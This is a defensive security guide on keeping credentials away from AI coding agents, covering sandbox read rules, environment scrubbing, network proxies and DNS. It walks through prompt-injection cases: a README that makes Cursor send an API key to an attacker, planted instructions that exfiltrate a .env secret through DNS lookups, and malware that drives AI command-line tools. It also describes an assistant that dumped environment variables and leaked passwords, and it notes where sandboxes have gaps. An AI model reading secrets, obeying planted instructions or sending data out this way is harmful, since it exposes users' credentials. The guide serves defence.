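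Descriptions of Claude Code's behaviour conflict on this point. The University of Vermont tells its users that `allowRead` overrides `denyRead`, and the developer site Arrange Act Assert warns that allowing reads of the project again also allows reads of its `.env` file. Under the October rule, however, a separate denial of `.env` should still block reads of that file. An installation may follow either rule, so the team should test with a dummy `.env` file before relying on the setting.

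In a project's settings, `.` means the project folder, but in the user's `~/.claude/settings.json` it means `~/.claude`, so the same configuration there would stop sandboxed commands from reading the project. For protection across all projects, Anthropic offers the `permissions.blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting. With some exceptions, it stops sandboxed commands from reading home folders and mounted drives but keeps the working directories readable. A developer who opens unfamiliar repositories should turn it on in the user settings, because a repository's author controls the project settings.

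Claude Code also merges the path lists from all the settings files it loads. A project's settings could therefore use `allowRead` to reopen a narrow path that the user's broader rule had blocked. An organisation can prevent this by setting `allowManagedReadPathsOnly` in its managed settings, which developers and projects cannot override. Claude Code then accepts `allowRead` entries only from the organisation, so the organisation must also supply the entry that reopens the project. Credential files can also go in the `sandbox.credentials` list, where no settings file can remove a denial that another has added.

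#### Patterns and symbolic links

The pattern `**/*.env` is a glob, where `*` matches any text in a name and `**` matches any chain of folders. It matches `production.env` but not `.env.local`, so the Codex example includes another pattern to cover files like the latter. That pattern also matches `.env.example`, a template that usually contains no secrets, and the agent may report that it cannot read the file.

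On Linux, Windows and Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), Codex searches for files that match a denial pattern before it starts the sandbox. `glob_scan_max_depth` limits how many folder levels it searches. Secrets below that depth or created after the search may stay readable. Exact paths are safer for files in known locations, which is why the Claude Code example names its `.env` files individually.

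Symbolic links can also leave gaps. A symbolic link is a file or folder entry that points to another location, and developers often use them to keep their settings in a shared "dotfiles" repository. On macOS, Claude Code's sandbox blocks both the link and the real location if the rule names the path literally. Anthropic doesn't promise this for patterns or for Linux, so in those cases a defender should list both locations and test each.

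### Matching the sandbox with a permission rule

A `denyRead` entry does not restrict Claude Code's built-in Read tool, so each credential file also needs a matching `Read` rule in the permission settings. According to the University of Vermont, the `Read` rule also applies to the built-in tools that search files.

Claude Code also adds the paths denied by `Read` permission rules to the sandbox's own deny list, so with the sandbox on, a single rule can restrict both the file tool and shell commands. A defender who has time to write only one list should therefore write the permission rules and turn on the sandbox, so that the rules also apply to programs the agent starts.

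Unlike sandbox rules, permission rules cannot block everything under `~` without also blocking the project inside it. Claude Code checks denials first, so no other permission rule could allow the project again. The example therefore blocks the home folder in the sandbox but lists individual paths for the Read tool, which can still read any credential file missing from that list.

The two kinds of rule also use different path syntax. In a sandbox setting, `/secrets` means a folder at the root of the filesystem, but in a `Read` rule it means a folder inside the project. A `Read` rule for the root folder would use `//secrets`. Someone who copies a path from one kind of rule to the other may protect the wrong folder without seeing an error.

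Codex needs no second list for its own file operations because its sandbox already covers them. A defender can get similar coverage in Claude Code by running the whole program inside Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a wrapper. Anthropic advises installing the runtime outside every folder the agent can write to, so the agent can't alter its own sandbox. Claude Code still has to read its own login, so that credential stays inside the sandbox with the agent unless the team supplies it another way.

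### Secrets that the tests need

File rules cannot give a password to a project's tests and withhold it from an agent that controls those tests. Suppose the tests connect to a database with a password from the `.env` file. The tests fail if the sandbox blocks the file, but if it allows the file, the agent can obtain the password by editing the tests, running them and reading their output.

Denying the file only to the Read tool does not solve this. A program the agent runs could still print the contents. In Claude Code, the denial also applies to sandboxed commands, so the tests would fail. Running the tests outside the sandbox after an approval prompt means relying on human review again, with its weaknesses. Anthropic warns that Claude can edit a script in the working directory and then run it with the user's full access, so the reviewer would have to check the test code as well as the command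 that starts it.

The most reliable solution is to make the secret nearly worthless to an attacker. The tests can use a local database with invented records and a password that works nowhere else. If they need an outside service, the team can create a separate test account with a low spending limit and no access to customer data. The agent can then read the `.env` file, and if a password leaks, the team has to do little more than replace it. The team has to keep real values out of the file, since a developer who briefly pastes in a production key to investigate a fault exposes it to the agent.

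Some tests need real data, for example because they compare results with a live system. The team can run those tests on a separate machine and show the agent only the results, after checking that the logs do not contain the password. For some services, the team can instead use a masked credential file, which gives the tests a placeholder rather than the real secret.

### Credentials in files the agent creates

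Blocking reads of existing credential files does not protect the copies of credentials that an agent makes during ordinary work. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro published a study of one such copy. When a user answers an approval prompt with "Yes, and don't ask again", Claude Code saves the approval as a permission rule in the project's `.claude/settings.local.json`. The rule may contain the exact command, including any password in it.

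*Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes how a password can leak without an attacker or prompt injection. A developer asks Claude to look at a database, and Claude proposes a command that includes the password from the project's configuration. When the developer permanently approves the command, Claude Code saves it, including the password, in a second file. If that file reaches a public repository, anyone can read the password.

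Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026) gives the counts:

| Where Apiiro looked | What it found |
| :- | :- |
| 104,185 current copies of the local settings file | 1,379 secrets in 1,122 files |
| Earlier versions of that file | 734 further secrets |
| Shared settings files, agent transcripts and other places | 426 further secrets, by subtraction |
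| Total | 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories |

Press reports cite different totals because some count files and others count secrets. The headline of Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) gives the number of public files, 1,122. The headline of Smith (2026), *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, gives the total number of secrets. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets and another 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to only 2,282 because 1,122 is the number of files. Replacing it with 1,379 secrets gives Apiiro's total of 2,539.

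About 1.1% of the current files contained a secret, but the share grew with use. According to Cornelißen, one in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes held one, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes. Developers should first check long-running projects, where they have approved many commands.

Database passwords were the most common kind, with 379 of the 1,379 secrets. Another 122 were administrative keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) adds these together to get 501 credentials that could open a database directly. This total assumes the credentials still work, which Apiiro did not test. Apiiro counted a value as real if it matched a provider's key format or appeared alongside a public server address. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was valid.

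Apiiro sells security products, but an earlier study supports its finding. Lakera's *Your AI Coding Assistant Just Shipped Your API Keys* examined the same settings file in packages published to the npm registry. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reports that 428 of about 46,500 packages included the file and 33 of those files contained live credentials. That rate, about one file in 13, is much higher than Apiiro's, but the studies sampled different projects and used different tests for a secret.

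#### Why the ignore rule fails

When Claude Code first saves the settings file in a repository, it adds the file to the user's personal ignore list, which tells Git which files to leave out of repositories. This list isn't shared with the project, so it applies only on that computer, and an ignore rule has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. Apiiro also found that the file isn't protected if its folder becomes a repository only after Claude Code has saved the file.

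Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on 7 November that people had created or committed the published copies by hand. Apiiro's data suggest that the agent often took part. In 539 of the 1,105 repositories that Apiiro traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file, though a developer may have first added it before Claude's commit. Either way, an entry in the project's own ignore list would have protected new copies on every machine.

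Cherny said Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands and that Anthropic was considering ways to prevent the problem, including basic secret scanning. He gave no release date. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than the model. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, only Claude Code saved the full approved command in a project file by default.

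#### Finding and removing the copies

Secret scanners find only some of these credentials. Apiiro ran two common scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 files and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they flagged 907 files (81%) and missed 215. Scanners work best on keys with a recognisable format, but a password in a database command can look like any other word.

GitHub's push protection, which blocks uploads containing recognised secrets, has a similar limit. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) tested credentials from 224 million public repositories and found that 51.8% of those still working were of kinds that push protection does not recognise. The median working credential had been public for 784 days, so an old leak may still be usable.

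Apiiro recommends searching both `.claude/settings.local.json` and `.claude/settings.json`, including deleted versions in the repository's history. The team should replace every credential it finds before cleaning up the files, because deleting a file leaves its contents in the history and in other people's copies of the repository. It can then stop Git from tracking the local settings file and add it to the project's own ignore list. Even a settings file that was never published needs cleaning, because the rule that restores the agent's access to the project also lets it read any password saved there.

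Users can avoid creating new copies of a secret by approving a command that contains it for one run only. Most database clients cannot connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox, so Claude Code is likely to keep asking for approval to run commands with database passwords. Blocking Claude from reading the configuration file also helps, since it cannot put a password it has never seen into a command.

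Developers also write secrets into other agent files. Radware's *The New .env* found live keys in instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, sometimes in notes on how to fix an invalid API key. GitGuardian found 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub and verified that 2,117 of them were valid. Blocking reads does not protect a key in an instruction file, because the agent program loads that file into the prompt at the start of every session. The developer has to remove the key from the file and rotate it.

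## Removing credentials from environment variables

An agent that can't open any credential files may still have secrets in its environment variables. File access rules don't cover these variables, because each running program holds its own copy in memory.

### How a variable reaches a command

Unix version 7 introduced environment variables in 1979 as a way to share values with processes, according to Trend Micro's *Unleashing Chaos*. Because each program normally passes copies to the programs it starts, a database password can travel a long way:

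1. A developer opens a terminal. The shell, the program that reads typed commands, runs a startup file such as `~/.zshrc`, which sets the password as a variable.
2. The developer starts the agent from that terminal, and the agent program receives a copy.
3. The agent runs the project's tests, and the test runner receives a copy from the agent.
4. The test runner starts the project's code and several helper tools, and each of them receives a copy too.

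Most of these programs don't need the password. Deleting the variable in the terminal doesn't remove it from an agent that is already running, so the developer has to restart the agent afterward. Codex and Claude Code also have settings that limit which variables they pass to the programs they start.

### What a dump exposes

An environment dump returns every variable in one step, including those an attacker didn't know about, whereas an agent collecting credentials from files has to find and open each one. The security company SRLabs found such a dump while testing an AI application. A malformed web request, sent without logging in, made the server display a debug page that included the administrator's username and password, which the application kept in environment variables.

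Even a dump that the developer requested to fix a build copies all the secrets into the agent's prompt and saved transcript.

Many developers put secrets in environment variables because conventional security advice is to keep them off the disk. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* considers this reasonable when only the team's own code runs in a container, but insecure when an agent can run commands there. On a laptop, the value often comes from a startup file or a `.env` file, so the variable is an extra copy of a secret that is still on the disk.

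The agent program may also write variables back to disk. Codex takes snapshots of the shell environment to speed up repeated commands. *The Shell Snapshot Blind Spot* (Vaughan, 2026) warns that these snapshots store API keys in plain text. Users can turn snapshots off by setting `shell_snapshot = false` in the `[features]` section of the Codex configuration.

#### Copies in other processes

A command may be able to read secrets from another process's environment even if its own contains none. On Linux, the `/proc` folder lists the variables that each process started with, and processes run by the same user can generally read one another's variables there. If the agent started with a GitHub token, a command might find the token in `/proc` even though the agent did not pass it on. Removing the variable from the running agent may not help, because `/proc` still shows the starting values.

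Claude Code's Linux sandbox normally gives commands a fresh `/proc` that hides other programs' environment variables. The sandbox can't set one up inside an unprivileged container, so Anthropic offers the `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting, which uses the container's existing `/proc` and exposes its process information. Anthropic recommends the setting only where the container itself provides the isolation. Anyone who turns it on should assume that the agent can read the environment variables of other programs in the container.

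Claude Code's file-reading tool runs outside the sandbox, so the fresh `/proc` does not restrict it. Starting the agent without the secret protects against both routes.

### Dumps by mistake and by injection

An agent may dump its environment variables because it can't find a configuration file. Many programs accept their settings from either a file or variables, so an agent that can't find the file has a reason to check the variables. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026), published by TechRadar in November 2026, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. The leaked credentials included production passwords and HR tokens. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files across ten sessions.

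Udinmwen notes that agents lack institutional memory and ignore past warnings, so telling an agent not to list its variables may work for only one session. Removing passwords from the environment variables would have kept the assistant from finding them there, but the configuration files would still have needed their own protection.

An attacker can also give the agent a reason to read environment variables. *Stealing Environment Keys from Cursor IDE with a Malicious README* (Odson and Morris, 2026) describes a demonstration by the AI security company 0DIN. A user pointed Cursor at a public repository whose README contained malicious instructions disguised as steps for fixing an error. Cursor listed the environment variables, picked out an API key and sent it to the attacker's web server.

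Cursor's approval prompts should have given the user a chance to stop this. Cursor offered to run each new command once or add it to a list of allowed commands. When a command went through PowerShell, a Windows command interpreter, Cursor added only the opening part, which starts the interpreter, so allowing one such command also allowed anything else PowerShell could run. Odson and Morris think approval fatigue has led many users to add this entry, but they give no figures. Teams should check their lists of allowed commands and remove interpreters such as PowerShell, Bash and Python.

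### Name filters and allowlists

An agent program can filter the environment variables it passes on by removing those with suspicious names or by keeping only approved ones. Codex has a built-in filter that removes any variable whose name contains KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, regardless of case. The table compares this filter with an allowlist of four names: `PATH`, `HOME`, `LANG` and `MONKEY_MODE`.

| Variable | What it holds | KEY/SECRET/TOKEN filter | Allowlist |
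| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `PATH` | Folders to search for programs | Passes | Passes |
| `HOME` | Location of the home folder | Passes | Passes |
| `LANG` | Language setting | Passes | Passes |
| `MONKEY_MODE` | Switch for a random-click test | Removed by mistake | Passes |
| `JAVA_HOME` | Location of Java | Passes | Removed; Java builds may fail |
| `GITHUB_TOKEN` | GitHub access token | Removed | Removed |
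| `AWS_SECRET_ACCESS_KEY` | Cloud key | Removed | Removed |
| `STRIPE_API_KEY` | Payment service key | Removed | Removed |
| `DATABASE_URL` | Database address, including a password | Passes by mistake | Removed |
| `PGPASSWORD` | PostgreSQL password | Passes by mistake | Removed |

The filter misses two of the five secrets and wrongly removes `MONKEY_MODE`, because "monkey" contains "key". The allowlist blocks all five secrets and wrongly removes only `JAVA_HOME`. The developer will probably notice a failed Java build and add `JAVA_HOME` to the list, but nobody is likely to notice that the filter let `DATABASE_URL` through until someone misuses the password in it.

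Vaughan's list improves the filter by also excluding `DATABASE_URL`, `REDIS_URL`, `*PASSWORD*`, `*CREDENTIAL*` and cloud provider prefixes such as `AWS_*`. It will still miss credentials in variables with company-specific names, such as `BILLING_LOGIN`.

Some tools do not report clearly that a variable is missing. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Shell Environment Policy* cites a problem in which Codex's filter removed tokens such as `SENTRY_API_TOKEN`, and the tools that needed them reported only that authentication had failed. A program may also use a default value without any error when a setting is missing, so a team should compare its test results before and after removing variables.

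An allowlist can also let a secret through, because it checks a variable's name and not its value. For example, `HTTPS_PROXY` holds the address of a company's network proxy, which may include a username and password. Whoever writes the allowlist has to check what each variable holds.

### Starting the agent from a clean environment

The most thorough approach is to keep secrets out of the agent program and then limit what it passes on.

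1. In an ordinary terminal, outside the agent, list the names of the variables and find out where each secret comes from. Remove the lines that set secrets in shell startup files.
2. Load each secret only for the program that needs it. NVIDIA recommends keeping secrets in a dedicated secrets manager and retrieving them on demand.
3. Start the agent with an empty environment plus the variables it needs.
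4. If the agent itself needs a secret, such as the key for its model provider, strip that variable from the programs it starts.
5. When a tool fails, find out which variable it lacks and add only that name.
6. Set a dummy variable in the terminal, start the agent as usual and ask it to check whether that one variable has a value.

On macOS and Linux, the `env -i` command starts a program with only the variables listed after it. This example starts Claude Code with the harmless variables from the table:

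```sh
env -i PATH="$PATH" HOME="$HOME" USER="$USER" TERM="$TERM" \
  LANG="$LANG" JAVA_HOME="$JAVA_HOME" MONKEY_MODE="$MONKEY_MODE" \
  CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB=1 claude
```

The last variable turns on Claude Code's subprocess scrubbing, which removes credentials from the environment of the programs it starts. A developer who has logged in to Claude Code normally doesn't need to pass it an API key.

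An agent running inside an editor inherits the editor's environment variables. The developer can start the editor from a clean environment in the same way, but editors may also read the shell's startup files when they open, so removing secrets from those files is more reliable.

Vaughan suggests diagnosing a failing tool by having Codex list its whole environment with inheritance set to `all`, then comparing that list with the terminal's environment. This would put any secret the filter missed into the prompt and transcript. Checking for one variable at a time avoids that.

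### Codex's shell environment policy

Codex controls inheritance through a group of settings called `shell_environment_policy`. It applies them in this order, according to Vaughan:

1. `inherit` chooses the starting set. `all` copies everything, `core` copies a few basic variables and `none` starts empty.
2. The built-in filter removes names containing KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, unless `ignore_default_excludes` is true.
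3. `exclude` removes names that match further patterns.
4. `include_only`, if it lists anything, removes every name that isn't on the list.
5. `set` adds variables with fixed values.

Descriptions of Codex's defaults conflict because OpenAI changed the defaults. Codex code change 1061 introduced the policy with `inherit` set to `core` and the name filter on by default. Code change 1904 later changed the `inherit` default to `all`. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, in an edition that recommends the GPT-5.5 model, also gives `all`, with the filter on. Under those defaults, Codex would treat the ten variables as the table's filter column shows, so its commands would receive `DATABASE_URL` and `PGPASSWORD`.

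OpenAI also publishes a key-by-key reference, which gives no default for either setting. A defender should set both explicitly in the configuration so that the protection doesn't depend on the installed version's defaults.

OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* recommends starting from `none` or `core` and adding what the task needs. This example belongs in `~/.codex/config.toml`, with its first line above any headings in square brackets:

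```toml
allow_login_shell = false

[shell_environment_policy]
inherit = "core"
ignore_default_excludes = false
experimental_use_profile = false
set = { JAVA_HOME = "/usr/lib/jvm/default", MONKEY_MODE = "on" }
```

The `set` line adds `MONKEY_MODE` after the filter has run, so the filter can't remove it. Secrets don't belong in this line, because the file that contains it is plain text. Vaughan's two guides differ on whether `core` includes `LANG`, so a team whose tools depend on that variable should set it explicitly.

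Codex's `allow_login_shell` setting, which is true by default, allows login shells, which read the user's profile files when they start. If those files set credentials, the variables that Codex removed come back. Even with the setting at false, Zsh reads `~/.zshenv` every time it starts. A sandbox that blocks reads of the home folder also blocks these files.

Sometimes a command needs a real token, so the policy has to pass it on. Vaughan's sample for this case starts from `core` and lists `SENTRY_AUTH_TOKEN` under `include_only`. According to Vaughan's account of the order in which the filters apply, this can't work, because `core` has already dropped the token and `include_only` can only remove variables. The configuration needs `inherit = "all"`, `ignore_default_excludes = true` and a complete `include_only` list. This is more fragile, because Codex passes on every variable if someone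 later deletes or empties the list. Where the service supports it, masking can give the command a placeholder instead of the token.

An organisation can set the policy for all its developers in `managed_config.toml`, which Vaughan ranks above the configuration files of users and projects.

### Claude Code's credential entries and scrubbing

Claude Code can remove environment variables in two ways. If a variable is listed under `sandbox.credentials.envVars` with the mode `deny`, Claude Code unsets it before every sandboxed command. The other way is the scrubbing variable in the launch example, which works whether or not the sandbox is on.

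| | Codex environment policy | Claude Code `deny` entries | Claude Code scrubbing |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Method | Allowlist, exclusions or both | Named variables to remove | Removal of credentials |
| Built-in name list | KEY, SECRET, TOKEN | None | Not set by the user |
| Programs covered | Programs that Codex starts; MCP servers have further settings | Sandboxed shell commands only | All programs that Claude Code starts |

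A Claude Code user would need five `deny` entries for the ten variables in the example. If someone later adds a sixth secret, sandboxed commands can read it until it has its own `deny` entry. Neither of Claude Code's methods is an allowlist, so a user who wants one has to build it into the launch command.

As with credential files, one settings file cannot remove a `deny` entry that another added. Entries for variables keep working even if someone turns off the sandbox's file limits, but they have no effect on commands that run outside the sandbox, including those the user has exempted.

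Scrubbing covers more programs. Anthropic says it strips credentials, but it may not recognise a password stored in a variable with an unusual name. A team can check by setting dummy values under its own variable names. Scrubbing also makes Claude Code ignore any setting that turns off the sandbox's file limits.

### Helper programs and MCP servers

The agent program starts some processes without a command from the model. In Claude Code, these include hooks, local MCP servers, language servers that analyse code, and the command that fills the status line. They all run outside the sandbox, so `deny` entries don't remove credentials from their environment. Scrubbing does apply to them, but an MCP server may need a credential to work.

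In Codex, the configuration for each local MCP server can set environment variables in two ways. `env` contains literal values, so any secret set there is stored in the configuration file. `env_vars` lists the names of variables to forward from Codex's own environment, which keeps the values out of the file, but Codex must have them. For a remote server, `bearer_token_env_var` names the variable from which Codex reads the access token, so no local server process needs a copy.

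A small launcher script can avoid both drawbacks for a local server. The configuration names the script as the server's command, which fetches the token from a secrets manager and starts the server with it. Other programs then don't inherit the token. The script has to be in a folder the agent can't write to. The token should allow only what the server needs, since the agent can still act through the server's tools.

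In June 2026, the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, an AI extension for Visual Studio Code, according to GitGuardian. The extension loaded MCP configuration from any folder a developer opened, without asking for consent. A malicious repository could therefore start its own server process, which inherited live AWS credentials from the developer's environment. The attack didn't require a model to follow an instruction or the attacker to search for a credential file.

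### Project settings that change the environment

Projects can also supply variables to the agent. On 25 February 2026, *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) described three flaws that the security company Check Point had found in how Claude Code handled project files. Anthropic had already fixed all three.

| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Anthropic's fix |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A project's hooks ran after the user trusted the folder, without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | A clearer warning when the project opens |
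| Project settings approved the project's own MCP servers, which started before the user could answer the trust prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | Servers wait for the user's approval |
| A project's environment value redirected Claude Code's traffic and exposed the API key | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | No API requests before the user accepts the trust prompt |

The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, involved the variable `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, which sets where Claude Code sends model requests. A project's settings file could point it to an attacker's server. Claude Code sent several requests at startup, before the user could respond to the trust prompt, and every request contained the user's full API key. The user only had to download the project and start Claude Code in its folder.

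Donenfeld and Vanunu found that an attacker with the stolen key could access files that other developers had uploaded to the same Anthropic workspace, delete files, or use up the team's credit.

Claude Code itself sent the key, so neither stripping variables from commands nor sandboxing shell commands would have prevented this theft. Limiting network access for the whole Claude Code process or checking the project's settings before opening it could have prevented it.

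Environment variables can redirect Codex too. Vaughan describes another Check Point finding, from December 2025, in which a `.env` file in a downloaded repository changed where Codex looked for its configuration. Codex then loaded the attacker's configuration and ran the commands in it. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0.

Waiting for the trust prompt protects only users who decline it. *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, August 2026) showed that a trusted project could still run code before the user typed anything. In Claude Code, the project's settings changed `PATH` so that a program inside the project ran instead of Git. Codex by then asked users to review hooks separately, but the project's configuration started an MCP server without a second review. That configuration can also list environment variables for Codex to pass to the server.

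Datadog suggests searching a project's configuration for settings that define variables or start programs, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove the project is safe. Many programs have variables that make them load code, so no list of dangerous names is complete. Datadog advises opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The agent still needs its own login there, so a team can give it a separate API key with a low spending limit, in a workspace that contains none of the team's files.

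## Controlling what leaves over the network

An agent may still hold secrets after a team has blocked its access to credential files and cleaned up its environment variables. Network controls can keep those secrets on the machine. They work best when a command sends a secret straight to an unknown server, and less well when the secret is first stored somewhere else or leaves through a service the team has approved.

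### Staging

An agent can stage a secret (store it to be sent later) in a temporary file, a project file, or a Git commit. Days may pass before the data leaves, and a different program may send it. Codex staged data in Waizman's test when it left a copy of the credentials in a temporary folder.

Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent copy a token into a project's test data, and the developer uploads the project the next day. The table shows what each control can do at each step.

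| Step | Approval prompt or classifier | Sandbox file limits | Egress proxy |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| The agent reads the token | Can refuse, if it reviews reads | Block the read if a rule denies the path | Not involved |
| The agent writes a copy into the project | Reviews an ordinary edit, if it reviews edits | Allow the write, which the agent needs for its work | Not involved |
| The agent commits the file | Reviews a routine commit | Codex blocks this by default; Claude Code allows it | Not involved |
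| The developer uploads the project | Not involved | Not involved | Not involved, because the upload runs outside the sandbox |

Only the first step involves an obviously secret file. Every later step is routine for developers and agents, so a reviewer who judges each one separately has little reason to object. A classifier that reads the whole session might connect reading the file with the commit, but it can't block an upload in another program the next day.

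Blocking the original read is therefore the best protection against staging. The developer can still catch a committed secret by reading the changes or running a secret scanner before uploading them. According to the June 2026 text of OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex makes the project's `.git` folder read-only for sandboxed commands, so an agent needs approval to commit.

If a sandboxed command can write to Git hooks or shell startup files, an attacker can also use it to plant code that later sends data with no network limits. Git hooks are scripts that Git runs at certain moments, such as before an upload, and shell startup files run whenever a terminal opens. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks writes to Git hooks and to shell startup files in the project folder. Anthropic provides no way to exempt a single path, but turning off the sandbox's file limits removes the protection.

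### The Nx compromise

A real theft in August 2025 combined AI tools, a staged file and an approved service. Nx is a build tool that developers install about six million times a week from npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, gives the maintainers' account. Attackers stole the project's publishing token and used it on 26 August to publish malicious versions of Nx and several related packages. The theft then ran as follows on each victim's machine:

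1. Installing the package automatically ran a script.
2. The script started AI command-line tools it found on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, with their permission prompts turned off. It asked them to list text and configuration files.
3. The AI tool saved the list in a temporary file. The list held only the locations of files.
4. The script collected credentials and the contents of files.
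5. The script created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and uploaded the collection there.

The AI tools only searched for files and had no part in the upload. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025) reports that this worked in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' safeguards sometimes intervened. A request for a list of file locations looks much less suspicious than a request to send passwords to a stranger.

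npm removed most of the malicious versions after about four hours. According to the maintainers' advisory, which OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* reproduces, two related packages stayed up until the next morning. GitHub disabled the repositories after they had been public for about eight hours, long enough for the attackers and anyone else to copy them. Wiz found more than a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the leaked data, dozens of working cloud and npm credentials, and about 20,000 other files. On 28 and 29 August, an attacker used stolen tokens to make more than 5,500 private repositories public. They belonged to over 400 users and organisations.

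An allowlist might not have stopped the upload, because the data went to `api.github.com`, which many development teams have to allow. A list containing only the npm registry would have blocked it if the installation ran inside the sandbox, but many installations didn't. An Nx extension for Visual Studio Code installed the newest version of Nx to check its version number, so some people became victims just by opening their editor. Network limits on a coding agent don't apply to an editor extension. To cover both, a team would need to limit the whole machine's network access or run the editor and the agent together in a restricted container.

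### How an egress proxy decides

An egress proxy turns the question of where a command may connect into a check at one point. Claude Code's sandbox worked like this in October 2026:

1. The operating system cuts the command off from the network. On Linux, the command runs in a separate network space with no connection to the outside. On macOS, the sandbox blocks connections other than the one to the proxy.
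2. Claude Code runs the proxy on the same machine, outside the sandbox, and sets environment variables that tell programs to use it.
3. A program asks the proxy to connect to a host, such as `registry.npmjs.org`.
4. The proxy compares the hostname with its lists of denied and allowed domains.
5. If the host is on neither list, the user, a classifier or a fixed setting decides.
6. If the host is allowed, the proxy looks up its address and refuses the connection if the name leads only to local addresses.
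7. The proxy connects and passes the traffic along, normally without decrypting it.

Without the first step, the proxy would not be a safeguard, because a program could ignore the environment variables and connect directly. That step also causes most of the inconvenience. Most database clients and plain SSH don't use these variables, so they can't connect even to an allowed host. Developers may be tempted to exempt such programs from the sandbox altogether.

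Codex makes several of these decisions differently. The table compares Claude Code's sandbox in October 2026 with Codex on a developer's machine in June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Default | Sandbox off, so no network limits; once on, the list of allowed domains is empty | Commands have no network access |
| Host not on the list | Depends on the mode: a prompt, a classifier's review, a refusal or a connection | Blocked when the proxy is on; the request can go to a reviewer |
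| Local addresses | Refuses allowed names that lead only to the machine itself or to link-local addresses; permits private company addresses | Blocks all of these, and private company addresses, without an explicit exception |
| Encrypted traffic | Checks the hostname and leaves the contents encrypted by default | Applies rules by destination; assume it leaves the contents unread unless current documentation says otherwise |

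#### Turning access on

Codex starts from the safer default, but turning on its network access without also turning on its proxy gives commands unrestricted access. The proxy alone has no effect, since it doesn't grant network access. This example for the older `workspace-write` mode lets commands reach only the npm registry:

```toml
[sandbox_workspace_write]
network_access = true

[features.network_proxy]
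enabled = true
domains = { "registry.npmjs.org" = "allow" }
```

A team that uses permission profiles should set the network rules in the profile instead. In Codex's lists, `*.example.com` covers subdomains but not `example.com` itself, and a deny rule always overrides an allow rule.

In Claude Code, the equivalent is to turn on the sandbox and list the hosts under `sandbox.network.allowedDomains`. An entry without a port number allows every port on that host.

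#### Hosts outside the list

Claude Code normally asks the user when a command needs to connect to a new host. "Yes" allows the host for the session. "Yes, and don't ask again" saves a rule that allows it in later sessions and also applies to the built-in web fetcher. In auto mode, Claude names the hosts that a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. The approval lasts only while that command runs.

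In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code lets commands connect to hosts that aren't on the allowlist. Setting `strictAllowlist` to true makes the proxy refuse those hosts in every mode. Teams should use it for unattended work, where nobody is there to judge an unfamiliar address. It works in user settings, managed settings or on the command line, but not in a project's own settings files. An organisation can also set `allowManagedDomainsOnly` so that a downloaded project can't add its author's server to the allowlist.

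#### Local addresses and encryption

Even connections to local addresses can be dangerous. Many cloud servers can request temporary credentials from a link-local address, so an agent running on one may be able to obtain new credentials. A service on the developer's machine may also run outside the sandbox and accept commands without a password. On macOS, turning on Claude Code's `allowLocalBinding` setting exposes all such services to sandboxed commands.

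An attacker who controls a hostname could also use DNS rebinding, making the name resolve to a public address during the check and a private one when the connection opens. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends adding a lower-level network control if hostile hostnames are a concern.

The hostname check relies on a name supplied by the program inside the sandbox. Some large hosting services receive traffic for many sites on shared servers, and Anthropic warns that a program could use one to reach a host that isn't on the list. Detecting this requires a proxy that decrypts the traffic and compares the real destination with the stated one.

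### Name lookups

Before a program connects to a host, it normally looks up the host's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). The machine sends the name to a resolver, usually run by the company or internet provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries a server run by the domain's owner. The owner can therefore see which names have been looked up, including any secrets in them, even if a firewall blocks every later connection.

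Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes a 2025 vulnerability in Anthropic's agent. Claude Code ran certain commands without asking because they were presumed harmless, including the network tools `ping`, `host`, `nslookup` and `dig`. Instructions planted in a source file got Claude to read a secret from the project's `.env` file and look up a hostname containing it. Each action was on the approved list, so the user received no prompt.

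Embrace The Red reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four tools from the list. Anthropic fixed it by 6 June, in version 1.0.4. OSV's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025) rates the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-55284, at 7.1 out of 10. Anthropic later retired all versions before 1.0.24, so current users aren't exposed. But users can recreate the problem by permanently approving one of these tools.

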